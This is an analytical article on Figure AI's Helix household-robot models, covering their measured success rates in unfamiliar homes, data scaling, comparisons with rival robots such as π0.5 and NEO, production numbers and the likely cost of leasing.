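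The calculation also suggests that many of the failures were mild. If the robot carried on after missing a toy, a failed trial would leave one or two on the floor on average, and plenty of parents would be happy with that. But a missed toy and a safety intervention both count equally as failures, and a customer would care much more about the second. A robot that left a toy behind in 60% of its runs would still be useful, but it would be hard to leave it alone in a house with children if someone had to stop it even once a week.

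The chore in the rented homes was also much narrower than the March cleanup. The robot only had to put toys in a basket, whereas in March it also had to handle a spray bottle, a towel, a pillow and a remote control. If Helix 2.5 could do all the extra jobs in 80% of attempts, its chance of completing the whole March cleanup in an unfamiliar home would fall from 40% to 32%.

### Helix 02 on familiar ground

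Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy for the same task, which it had trained on data from the test location. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task-specific data, in homes it had never seen. Figure describes this as halving what it takes to specify a behaviour while deploying it 30 times as widely. The 30 is just the number of homes, so it gives little indication of how widely the skill would work.

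The comparison supports Figure's main argument about cost. A company that has to collect data in every home has costs that grow with its number of customers, while one that can collect data once for each chore spreads that cost over more customers as it sells more robots. Halving the data also helps, but much less than not having to collect more for each new home.

爱范儿 describes Helix 2.5 as having caught up with the success rate that Helix 02 achieved at a single site. Helix 2.5 completed between 40% and 67% of its trials, depending on the chore. If Helix 02 did about equally well in a place where it had trained, it also failed often.

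This is the closest thing there is to a success rate for Helix 02 on household chores. It isn't a success rate for the March video, because the policy in that video may have had far more data than the one in the comparison. But it makes it harder to believe that the robot tidied the living room almost every time, so it matters more that the number of takes is missing.

### More recordings, smaller errors

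Figure also tested whether more recordings would keep improving the model. During training, a network predicts the next action in a recording, and the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Figure pretrained four models of the same size on different portions of Index. Each portion contained the previous one and was twice as large, so the largest had eight times as much data as the smallest. Figure then gave all four models the same training on robot tasks and measured how well they predicted the robot's next action.

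The loss fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Figure used the three smaller models to predict the loss of the largest before training it, and the prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in loss across the four models. If the loss had hypothetically fallen from 0.500 to 0.400, the prediction would have been off by about 0.0005.

Developers of language models use similar curves, known as scaling laws, to decide whether a bigger training run is worth the money. Figure says it is the first to measure such a curve for the transfer of skills from people to a humanoid robot. Another robotics company, Generalist, reported in 2025 that its models improved in a similar way with more data and computing power.

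A common form for such a curve is L = E + A/D^α, where L is the loss, D is the amount of data, and E, A and α are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Three models are just enough to determine three constants, so if Figure used this form, only the fourth model tested it. One accurate prediction across one doubling is encouraging, but it is not much evidence about what would happen with 100 times more data, or between six and seven further doublings.

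Figure also can't predict from a lower loss how many more beds its robots would make. The loss compares one predicted action with one recorded action, so it doesn't capture how a robot's small errors build up over a whole chore. Figure's success rates compare full pretraining with none, so they don't show whether another doubling would raise 56% to 58% or to 75%. As 华尔街见闻 points out, Figure also kept model size fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that larger models would do better.

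The kind of data probably matters as much as the amount. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* cites research by Fanqi Lin and colleagues, who collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran robots 15,000 times. Their robots kept improving as the demonstrations covered more places and objects, but further demonstrations in the same setting eventually added little. This favours Index, which draws on homes in more than 100 countries. The researchers' tasks were simpler than tidying a room, though, so the pattern may not hold for a robot that walks around while it works.

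Figure is acting as though the curve will continue. It has made an initial commitment to buy $3.5 billion of computing power from the cloud company Nscale, with the first machines due in the second half of 2027. Figure calls Helix 2.5 a first piece of evidence that skills learned from people can carry over to new places, and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

### Does a robot that fails 44% of the time generalize?

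Two robotics executives quickly criticized the results, and 极客公园 reported both criticisms. Tony Zhao, who runs the household robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability, and pointed to the 183 failures. Zhao had also challenged Figure after the January dishwasher video, asking why the robot handled only plastic dishes. Adcock responded with a video of it handling glass.

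Zhao's company, Sunday, competes with Figure and had reported that its own robot folded clothes with a 99.1% success rate. 极客公园 explains that this number isn't comparable with Figure's 62%, because each of Sunday's trials was a single garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. But Zhao's main point doesn't depend on the comparison, since few people would leave a robot alone with their belongings if it failed at almost half of its jobs.

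Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but said the rates proved that imitation learning can't generalize. By his definition, a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place.

That definition combines a robot's overall reliability with the effect of an unfamiliar home, and the two are better kept separate. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time both in homes it knows and in new ones is unreliable, but the new surroundings aren't the cause. They are the problem if it succeeds 99% of the time in homes it knows and 56% in new ones. Figure's robot may be closer to the first case, since the older Helix 02 did about as well in a place it knew as Helix 2.5 did in new homes, but the two models differ in other ways. Figure could test this directly by running Helix 2.5 in the homes where it collected the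 task-specific data and comparing the results with those from the 30 new homes.

If new homes cause most of the failures, Figure needs recordings from more homes. If the robot fails at a similar rate everywhere, it may need better hands, more practice at recovering from mistakes, or training on its own failures. In that case, millions more videos of people might do little to help.

The homes may also not have varied much. The writer for 极客公园 considered the test a major advance but thought they looked like 30 well-lit show homes. All were in one part of California, and rented homes without residents are probably less cluttered than most. Figure's staff also ran the trials and counted the successes. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company has tested any of its home demonstrations.

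Even with those reservations, the test is much stronger evidence than the March video. Figure set fixed rules, repeated each chore 140 times and published a result that competitors could ridicule. A robot that only replayed memorized movements couldn't have made 94 beds in homes it had never entered.

### The apple and the table

Elon Musk, who had asked in March whether someone was steering Figure's robot, said at the TomorrowX Summit on 18 November 2026 that most humanoid demonstrations were staged and relied on pre-programmed movements. He gave the example of a robot that can pick up an apple from a table but can no longer find the apple if someone moves the table.

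Adcock posted a 41-second video in response five days later. 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) describes it. A Figure 03 picks up an apple from a table when asked, then puts it back. Someone moves the table and asks for the apple again. The robot finds the table in its new position, walks over and picks up the apple.

Adcock called the performance "zero shot and fully autonomous". Müller (2026), in Notebookcheck, takes this to mean that the robot had no specific training for the scenario, so none of its training data came from that scene. The robot had presumably learned to pick up objects elsewhere, as it had learned to fold towels before it entered the rented homes.

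The video does answer Musk's example, since a robot that had stored the apple's coordinates would have reached for where the apple had been. But Figure's robots had long used cameras to find objects, including parcels on a moving belt, so failure would have been more surprising than success.

Müller points out that Musk hadn't specified whether the robot would already be moving when the table shifted. In Adcock's video it wasn't. It had finished one grasp and received a new instruction, so it could start again with a fresh view of the room. If someone pulled the table away while the robot was reaching for the apple, it would have to stop reaching, recover its balance and start walking. Helix may be able to do this, since System 1 takes in new camera images as it works, but the video doesn't test it.

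快科技 also notes that 41 seconds of video can't show how the robot would cope with unfamiliar places in general, or prove that it was working autonomously. The 420 trials in September are far more informative about unfamiliar places because Figure reported how often the robot failed. Musk promised that within a month or two Tesla would demonstrate what Optimus could really do, without staging or pre-programmed movements.

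## How other household robots performed in 2025 and 2026

Before Figure released its living room video, a Figure 03 had already tidied the area around a sofa in a demonstration. It moved a laptop and other items, used a bag to clear away toys and repositioned a pillow. A month before the living room video, Rivière and Denain (2026) cited the demonstration in *Where Autonomy Works*, their review of autonomous robots' abilities for the research group Epoch AI. They thought the setting looked controlled and saw no sign that the robot could do the same anywhere else.

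### Epoch AI's assessment

Rivière and Denain defined a set of tasks and gathered the available evidence from demonstrations and deployments, without running any robots themselves. They looked at how reliably robots did each task, how fast they were compared with a person, what they cost, and whether the skill transferred to new places and objects. For each task they considered whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, and put the task in one of five classes, from "early research stage" to "production deployment".

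No household chore reached even the fourth class, pilot deployment. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest, and Rivière and Denain classed both as "validated in lab", meaning robots had shown most of the necessary skills in controlled settings with reasonable reliability. Cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash and watering plants were a class lower, and cooking ranked lowest.

Kitchen cleaning ranked low because no single robot could load the dishwasher, put everything else away and wipe the surfaces. Figure had the most complete dishwasher demonstration, but its robot worked about 40% slower than a person and handled only larger items, not forks and knives. Figure also hadn't shown it working in a new kitchen.

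The strongest evidence on laundry came from businesses. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. In a later deployment, DYNA's system folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. Helix 2.5 succeeded on about 89% of towels, so it failed roughly ten times as often. But DYNA's robot had a much easier job, because it folded uniform items for commercial clients and didn't have to find a surface in a stranger's home.

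Figure compares better on speed. Rivière and Denain found that household robots took two to ten times as long as people, and companies often sped up their bedroom videos, up to tenfold. Figure says its May 2026 bedroom video ran at normal speed. Rivière and Denain consider speed a secondary problem in a home because the owner can do something else while the robot works.

They estimate that a robot priced at around $20,000 would open up a large consumer market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. A weekly cleaner, at the average US price of $175 per visit, costs $20,000 in a little over two years. It would take 14 years of weekly cleaning to cost as much as Figure 03, which they price at $130,000.

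Their main concern was transfer, and they advise that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed". By that standard, the March video provides little evidence of transfer. They found good evidence of it for only two household chores, laundry and tidying, and much of the evidence for each came from Physical Intelligence.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence released its π0.5 model in April 2025, almost eleven months before Figure's living room video. The model controlled wheeled robots with two arms and simple grippers. The company took the robots to homes that were not in the training data and asked them to put away dishes, make beds and clear bedroom floors.

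If someone asks a π0.5 robot to "clean the bedroom", the model first writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces one second of movement as 50 small actions. This makes some mistakes easier to diagnose than in Helix, where System 2 passes on a vector that people can't read. If the π0.5 robot picks up a shoe instead, an engineer can check whether the model chose the wrong step or carried out the right one badly.

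The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from the same type of wheeled robot. Physical Intelligence added recordings from stationary robots in many other homes and from other types of robot, as well as images and text from the web. To find out what each source contributed, it trained versions of the model with one source left out of each.

| Training data | Success at cleaning tasks | Success at moving requested objects, including new kinds, into a drawer |
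|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The stationary robots' data mattered most, even though those robots couldn't drive around a room. The recordings came from many more homes, and picking up a cup takes similar arm movements whether or not the robot has wheels.

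Web data made almost no difference to cleaning, but it helped a lot when the robot had to identify a kind of object missing from its robot data. This is more reason to suspect that Helix 2.5, which Figure pretrained without web data, may be weak at unusual requests.

Physical Intelligence also trained a version of π0.5 on data from the test homes, to see how well the robot would do in familiar surroundings. The ordinary π0.5, with about 100 homes in its training data, did almost as well. Unfamiliar surroundings therefore caused few of its remaining failures, at least on these chores. Figure hasn't published a similar comparison for Helix 2.5.

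The 83% is an average over parts of a chore, such as the share of objects that ended up in the right place. A robot with an independent 83% chance of putting away each toy would clear a room of 14 toys only about 7% of the time. Helix 2.5 cleared the room 40% of the time, equivalent to about 94% per toy. That doesn't prove Figure's robot was better, because some of Physical Intelligence's subtasks may have been harder than dropping a toy in a basket.

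π0.5 also did much worse at some chores. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested it in an unfamiliar home after further training on robot data from other homes. It succeeded at tidying a spice rack 32% of the time and the top of a dresser 25% of the time. The researchers then had people do the chores in the target home while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists, and collected about three hours of recordings for each chore. Training on these as well raised the success rates to 71% and 50%.

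Three hours of filming costs less than bringing in a robot and a teleoperator, but few customers would want to do it for every chore. More important for Figure, the recordings of people helped only when the model had already learned from varied enough robot data. Without that variety, the model represented human and robot recordings largely separately, so what it learned from one didn't carry over to the other.

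Helix 2.5 learned from recordings of people first and robot data second, yet its success rate rose sharply. Both results can be right, since Figure had far more human recordings and a robot with more human-like hands. But Kareer and colleagues' result gives Figure a good reason to test whether a broad mix of robot data would improve Helix further.

### What π0.7 added

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a 2026 model from Physical Intelligence that can learn from bad examples as well as good ones. Each recording is labelled with how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and where the robot made mistakes. The labels let the network learn what separates skilled behaviour from clumsy behaviour, instead of learning a blend of the two. The operator can then ask for a fast attempt of quality 5. To avoid learning such a blend, Figure threw away about a third of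 its demonstrations when it trained its parcel robot in 2025. Labels would let a company use that data.

π0.7 can also work from pictures of what should happen next. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, so a second model generates an image of the scene a few moments ahead, with the gripper in place. That model learned from web images and videos, so it can sometimes picture a situation that the robot data doesn't cover.

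According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 made espresso, folded laundry, peeled vegetables and took out a trash bag without chore-specific training. Helix 2.5, by contrast, needed a separate checkpoint for each chore. π0.7 also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert teleoperators did on their first attempts with that robot.

A person could also talk π0.7 through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers could then train a version of the model on those spoken instructions so that it would generate the steps itself next time. If this works reliably, an owner could teach a robot some new chores by coaching it, whereas Figure has to collect task-specific data. Coaching probably works only when the robot already knows the individual movements, because a robot that can't grip a dial can't follow an instruction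 to turn it.

### Does a home need legs and fingers?

In the experiments by Kareer and colleagues, the model controlled the wheeled robot with 16 numbers at each step: seven for each gripper (six to position and turn it, and one to open or close it) and two to drive the base. The first Helix needed 35 for the upper body alone, and Helix 02 also controls the legs. A teleoperator has to control each extra joint, and a policy can make mistakes with it.

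Legs also create a safety problem. A wheeled robot normally stays upright when it loses power, but a humanoid can fall on whoever is next to it. Suppose Figure 03's centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor. If the 61-kilogram robot fell flat, it would release up to about 540 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 11 metres.

Legs are most useful on stairs, which stop an ordinary wheeled base. They also let a robot step over clutter or squeeze through a gap, as Figure 03 did between the coffee table and the couch. Rivière and Denain count fitting into human spaces as an advantage of humanoids in the home. But most of the living room cleanup was on one level floor, where a wheeled robot could have reached nearly everything.

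Fingers were more clearly useful in the March demonstration. Figure 03 held a spray bottle and pulled the trigger with the same hand, and it turned a remote control without putting it down. A robot with simple grippers would probably need both arms for either task. Toys, pillows and towels are much easier to handle, and Physical Intelligence's robots could already manage similar objects.

Grippers have also proved more capable than some experts expected. The man who devised a set of chore challenges for humanoids said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using vision alone. But Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots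 succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across these challenges, and took about five times as long as a person to unlock a door.

The March video was unusual because the robot had legs and fingers. Wheeled robots had already tidied rooms they had never seen. It is less clear whether legs and fingers make a household robot better. Someone who lives in a small apartment and wants the toys picked up would probably do better with a cheaper robot on wheels, while a family in a three-storey house might need one with legs. A human-like body could also make it easier for a robot to learn from recordings of people, although Kareer and colleagues transferred skills learned this way to robots with grippers.

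### NEO, a humanoid with people on call

The nearest commercial rival to Figure 03 is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. NEO weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms), about half as much as Figure 03, and costs $20,000 or about $500 a month. When 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) called NEO "the world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot".

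1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that people booked 10,000 robots in five days, the company's entire planned production for the first year. By 30 April 2026, its California factory was making NEOs, but most were going to 1X's own employees for testing at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries. Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called the robot "upcoming" on 3 November, so it seems that no ordinary customer had one by then.

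1X plans to use teleoperation as part of the service. Oitzman (2025) explains in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* that owners can book a remote operator for chores the robot doesn't know. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the operators wear Quest 3 VR headsets and work at times the owner has scheduled. NEO still had to learn jobs such as loading a dishwasher and fetching a bottle of water from the fridge.

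The operators also produce training data. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the first buyers must agree to let 1X employees see inside their homes through the robot's cameras. Chief executive Bernt Børnich said, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product." Owners can mark rooms as off limits and have people's faces blurred. Many people will still dislike the arrangement, but 1X tells them about it before they buy, whereas Tesla hadn't advertised the operators behind its robots in 2024.

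Operators are also expensive. If a household books one for an hour a day and each hour costs 1X $15, the total is $450 a month, nearly all of the subscription, before 1X has paid for the robot. The company therefore needs NEO to do most chores without an operator fairly quickly.

There is little independent evidence that 1X's NEO can do household chores autonomously. 1X (2026) announced in January that NEO could use a video model to attempt tasks with objects and in places it had never encountered. A month later, Rivière and Denain judged that NEO's plant-watering demonstration didn't appear to be autonomous. In July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) described new hands with touch sensing and force control, but concluded that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

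Koetsier describes a video in which 1X employees set the detached head of a defective NEO above some books and asked it to choose a film. The head operated an Apple TV and started *The Lord of the Rings*. Figure 03 showed impressive dexterity when it handled the remote in March, but a household robot could often control a television more easily over the home network.

### Google DeepMind's humanoids

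Google DeepMind's earlier robot models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, controls the whole body (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that a humanoid running it could cross a room and tidy up, but that Google DeepMind's own results showed it was slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. Figure had a fairly short lead in this kind of control, having shown Helix 02 walking and handling dishes six months earlier.

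The next version followed in November. In its announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid in a proof-of-concept trial had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is closer to Figure's work at BMW than to the March video, because a production line is much more predictable than a living room.

### Comparing the results

These success rates can't be used to rank the robots. The companies chose different chores, scored them differently and tested in different places, and each rate comes from the company that built the system.

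| System | Robot's body | Chores | Unfamiliar home? | Published result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 02, March 2026 | Legs, five-fingered hands | Living room cleanup | Probably not | One video, no success rate | Nobody |
| Helix 2.5 | Legs, five-fingered hands | Toys, towels, beds | Yes | 56% of whole chores | Figure |
| π0.5 | Wheels, two grippers | Kitchen and bedroom cleaning | Yes | 83% of subtasks | Physical Intelligence |
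| π0.7 | Several types of robot | Folding a T-shirt | The type of robot was new to laundry | Similar to expert teleoperators' first attempts | Physical Intelligence |
| NEO | Legs, five-fingered hands | General housework | No known customer deliveries by early November 2026 | None from customers' homes | Nobody |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Humanoid | Picking and packing car parts | No, a factory | 96% | Google DeepMind |

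Broader averages aren't much more helpful. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's AI Index finding that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. Helix 2.5 failed half as often, but its score would have been lower on a longer list of chores or one that included cooking.

A fairer method is to have different policies attempt the same task and record which does better. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments of this kind, with chess-style ratings, because they need fewer expensive trials than testing every policy on every task. One such service, RoboArena, relies on volunteers to compare pairs of policies. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams have already gamed it by signing up to judge and then often leaving their assigned evaluations unfinished.

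Helix would be hard to enter in a contest like that, because Figure hasn't released the weights and the policy is built for Figure's own robot. But Figure and Physical Intelligence could each take a robot to the same ten homes, scatter the same toys, and have an independent observer count how many each robot puts in the basket.

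## Figure's plan for a robot in every home

By late 2026, none of these companies had put general-purpose robots into large numbers of homes. Figure wants a robot in every home, and Brett Adcock said in TIME's *The Robot in Your Kitchen* in October 2025 that "every home will have a humanoid." Household help has been part of the company's vision from early on, but Adcock has changed the dates and the price several times.

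### Why Figure works in factories as well

Figure's early plan was to put robots in the labour force first and homes later. Adcock told Fast Company Middle East that the company wanted revenue as soon as possible, which meant "doing things that are technically easier". He also thought people would want to see a good safety record before trusting a robot at home, according to Zou, Parikh and Segal's (2025) report for Contrary Research. In April 2025 he expected robots to spread over roughly ten years from indoor workplaces to homes, then to outdoor work such as farming, and finally to space, according to a summary of the podcast *Moonshots EP 160* (2025).

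Figure's industrial work started a little later than planned. New Atlas reported that in 2023 the company planned to have robots doing useful work on site by the end of 2024. Fortune noted in March 2024 that Figure still had no commercial product, and Del Rey found that its robot at BMW practised outside production hours until March 2025. By then Figure had a second customer, which Video Highlight's *A Humanoid Robot in Every Home?* describes only as one of the world's largest logistics companies. The retail group Catalyst Brands has since become a customer.

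Figure began developing household skills long before its factory work was finished. At the launch of Figure 03, the company argued that a robot able to handle the variability of a home could also do the widest range of jobs at work. Sacra's *Figure 03 Brings Humanoids Home* similarly argues that clutter, pets, fragile dishes and spoken requests would give Figure more varied training data than a factory can. Chores like the living room cleanup give engineers that variety, while conveyor work brings in money and thousands of hours of running time.

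The argument works best if one model learns from both kinds of work. Adcock says one model does, but Figure used a separate checkpoint for each chore in its September 2026 tests. Sorting a million parcels won't help a robot tidy toys unless the two policies share some of their training.

Figure has its robots practise housework in a mocked-up home on its campus in San Jose. In Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, Molly O'Shea describes watching a Figure 03 wipe a table, put away cups and clear up toys there in spring 2026. Adcock told her that nobody was teleoperating it. O'Shea is an outsider who saw the routine in person, but Figure had set up the room.

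### Home trials since 2025

After announcing the first Helix in February 2025, Figure planned to start alpha testing (the first trials of an unfinished product) in homes later that year, according to New Atlas' *Figure's humanoid robots will take on your household chores this year* (2025). The Decoder reported that this was two years earlier than planned. Adcock explained in EMARKETER's *Figure AI to start testing humanoid robots in homes* that Helix was "advancing faster than any of us anticipated".

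He was less definite about when the robots would be useful. In mid-2025 he said useful work in the home was "single-digit years away", according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI founder Brett Adcock says there will soon be as many*. In July he gave general robotics 24 months, or until July 2027. When TIME visited that autumn, the robot kept dropping laundry and couldn't pick it up again. eWeek's *Is Figure 03 the ‘Model T’ moment for robots?* reports that Adcock admitted Figure was "not there yet" and hoped to be ready for the home by 2026.

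Figure doesn't appear to have tested robots with families in 2025, since alpha testing hadn't begun when the podcast host Peter Diamandis visited in February 2026 for *Moonshots EP 229* (2026). Diamandis described Adcock's new timetable in Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot*. A few robots would work in real households in 2026, while Figure counted how often a person had to intervene. Pilots would grow from tens of robots to thousands in 2027 and 2028, with mass production and broad availability in 2028 or 2029.

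Figure's other goal for 2026 was to put a robot in an unfamiliar home and have it do useful work for days with minimal help. It came closest in the September test in 30 rented homes, where the robots completed 56% of the trials. But time limits kept any trial from lasting much more than 15 minutes, and presumably no families were in the homes. The test was therefore good evidence of how the robots perform in unfamiliar rooms, but hardly any evidence of whether they could work for days around people.

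On a podcast published on 16 November, Adcock said he hoped a robot could do chores for several hours in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", though he stressed that he couldn't promise it. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts this at around May 2027. Figure had planned on days of work in 2026, but by the end of that year Adcock was hoping for hours of it in 2027. Delays of this size are ordinary in robotics, but this one matters to anyone planning to lease a robot, because Figure plans to start consumer sales only after it has shown that the robot is safe and reliable.

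### A thousand robots

Figure has made clear progress in manufacturing. The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025) reported that the first production line could make up to 12,000 robots a year. In October 2025, Figure set a goal of 100,000 robots in four years. By February 2026, it was making one robot every three hours and planned to reach one every 30 minutes within months, according to TBPN Digest. Figure published its own account, *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, in April. The latest total comes from a company meeting that Koetsier summarized in November in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (2026).

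| Date | Target or stated rate | Figure 03 robots built so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Up to 12,000 a year from the first line | None announced |
| October 2025 | 100,000 in four years | Not published |
| February 2026 | One every 3 hours, then one every 30 minutes "within months" | Not published |
| April 2026 | One an hour | Over 350 |
| November 2026 | About 40,000 a year at full capacity | Over 1,000 |

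Figure can't have kept up the rate of one robot an hour that it says it "demonstrated". From the end of April to the meeting in early November, it built about 650 robots, or 3.4 a day. At one an hour, a factory running 40 hours a week would have built that many in 16 weeks. To reach 100,000 by October 2029, Figure would have to build about 93 a day from now on, 27 times its recent pace. A factory with a capacity of 40,000 a year could do it, if there were customers for the robots.

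In April, slightly more than 80% of robots passed their final inspection the first time. Reworking the rest is tolerable at one robot an hour but expensive at a hundred a day.

Outside estimates are less reliable than these totals. In *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, Koetsier suggested shipments of 60 robots in February, 120 in March and perhaps 240 in April. These add up to 420, which is hard to reconcile with Figure's own count of "over 350" robots built in total by late April. Adcock had posted a chart of monthly production, but its vertical axis had no scale, as Durden (2026) pointed out in *Figure CEO Says Humanoid Robots Could Soon Enter Homes*.

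"Shipped" is also a loose term here, because most of the robots stay with Figure, which assigns them to research, data collection, housework and the development of commercial uses. In November Adcock said there were "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. By that count, he had met the goal he gave O'Shea in the spring of having more robots than people there. Companies worldwide shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research estimates in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

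When Figure agreed to buy computing power from Nscale, Adcock said that reaching every home was "largely constrained by data and compute". He doesn't think factory capacity is holding the plan back. Data is arriving quickly, with people uploading 81 minutes of footage to Index every second by the November meeting, more than twice the rate in September. But the first Nscale machines aren't due until after the six-month deadline he set himself in November.

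He also told employees that a new model trained on Index was "baby AGI", a first sign of general intelligence in robots, and called it the most significant moment of his career in robotics. Koetsier's summary gives no test results for the model. Repeating the 30-home test with chores that Figure hadn't trained the model to do would check the claim.

Figure has finished designing its next robot, Figure 04, which Adcock compares to the first iPhone. In 2024 he expected to need at least three generations of hardware to make a robot reliable enough for commercial use, according to *The Man Taking on Tesla in the Race for Humanoid Robots* (2024). Figure 03 is the third generation. A household that waits until 2028 may well get the fourth or fifth, so the robot in the March video could turn out to be a development machine.

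### What an hour of housework would cost

Adcock's price has risen as the product has come closer. In August 2024 he thought Figure could build a robot for under $20,000 at high volume and lease it for about $100 a month. By March 2025 the lease was about $300, and Diamandis gave the same price in February 2026. That spring Adcock told O'Shea "maybe like four or five, six hundred bucks a month", and Durden quotes him as saying "something like $600". Those are his own recorded words, so $400 to $600 is the best guide to the price he now has in mind. It is also close to the $499 a month that 1X charges for NEO.

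Diamandis calculated that $300 a month comes to forty cents an hour, which is correct only if the robot works 24 hours a day. But it has to recharge, and few homes have that much housework. Adcock wants the robot to do the laundry and the dishes every day and tidy the house several times a day, which might take two hours a day. Eight hours a day would be realistic for a large family, or if the robot works very slowly.

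| Useful work per day | Hours in a 30-day month | Cost per hour at $300 a month | Cost per hour at $600 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 60 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 8 hours | 240 | $1.25 | $2.50 |

These are hours of robot time, and household robots have generally taken at least twice as long as people. At $600 a month and two hours of use a day, work that would take a person one hour therefore costs at least $20. Diamandis puts the minimum wage in most US states at $15 to $20. For a household with modest needs, the robot would cost about as much as paying someone, though it would be there every day and wouldn't need booking. It looks much cheaper only with heavy use or at the old price.

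The lease also has to pay for the robot. Adcock told O'Shea that a Figure 03 costs "well under $100,000" to build, about 90% less than Figure 01. Koetsier and Diamandis both say the 90% reduction is relative to Figure 02, and Figure hasn't published a unit cost that would show which is right. If the robot costs $60,000, a lease of $600 a month takes more than eight years to cover it, before repairs. At $20,000, it takes under three years. The plan therefore depends on reaching the 2024 cost target, or on a robot that can do housework for most of a decade.

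### What a household needs beyond the video

A living room cleanup lasts a few minutes, but a leased robot would have to work unsupervised for hours. Diamandis reported that Figure's robots had worked for 67 hours with one error. At two hours of housework a day, that would be about one error a month. Most people could tolerate a dropped sock that often, but not a dropped pan of boiling water, which is one of the accidents Diamandis worries about. The robot isn't close to one error a month at household chores. At the 44% failure rate from the rented homes, a family that asked for three chores a day would see more than one failure daily.

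Children and pets change the room while the robot is working in it. A toddler can grab the robot's leg from behind, or a cat can lie down where a basket of toys hides it from the head cameras. An industrial arm can stop when someone comes too close, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall over, so it has to finish the step or find somewhere safe to put its foot.

Stairs were a particular weakness, because System 0 originally had no camera input and couldn't detect steps ahead. Figure needed hand-tuned modes and an operator to get a robot over them. In April 2026, Figure connected System 0 to the head cameras. Software combines the images into a 3D model of the surroundings, which goes into the network along with the joint readings. Figure trained the new version in simulation on thousands of varied terrains, and says a robot using the same weights climbed real stairs with no further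 adjustment.

This removes one of the clearest obstacles to using the robot in a home, but Figure hasn't said how often the robot falls on stairs. A robot that carries laundry and toys between two floors might take ten flights a day, or 3,650 a year. If it completes 99.9% of them safely, it would still fall three or four times a year, perhaps with someone below it.

Repairs are harder in homes than in a factory with spare robots. Figure has built recall procedures and a system for managing field service, including in private homes. It has also built software that lets a robot keep working after a minor fault, and trained robots to cope with losing a knee, hip or ankle joint. "Months ago, we'd lose a knee, the robot would just fall," Adcock told O'Shea. Now the robot can hobble away while another takes over, but a home has no other robot, so chores have to wait until a technician arrives.

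Leasing helps here, since Figure would still own the robot and could replace or recall it. But a family would also want to know whether they would be charged for days when the robot is broken, and who would pay for the damage if it floods the kitchen. Figure hasn't put the robot on sale, so there is no consumer lease to check.

### Rodney Brooks's objections

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks investors are wasting their money on today's humanoids. He called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking", according to a Fortune article first published in September 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

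Brooks's main argument is about touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, packed most densely near the fingertips. Engineers could train AI on huge collections of speech and images, but they have no comparable tradition of recording touch. Brooks criticizes Figure and Tesla for training robots on videos of people and assuming that dexterity will follow. A video of someone buttoning a shirt shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when the button starts to slip.

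The touch sensors in Figure 03's fingertips partly answer Brooks's argument. A handful of sensors is far fewer than 17,000 receptors, though nobody knows how many a robot needs for housework. Figure has a stronger reply in the September test, a year after Brooks made his argument, when pretraining on recordings of people raised the success rate from 8% to 56%.

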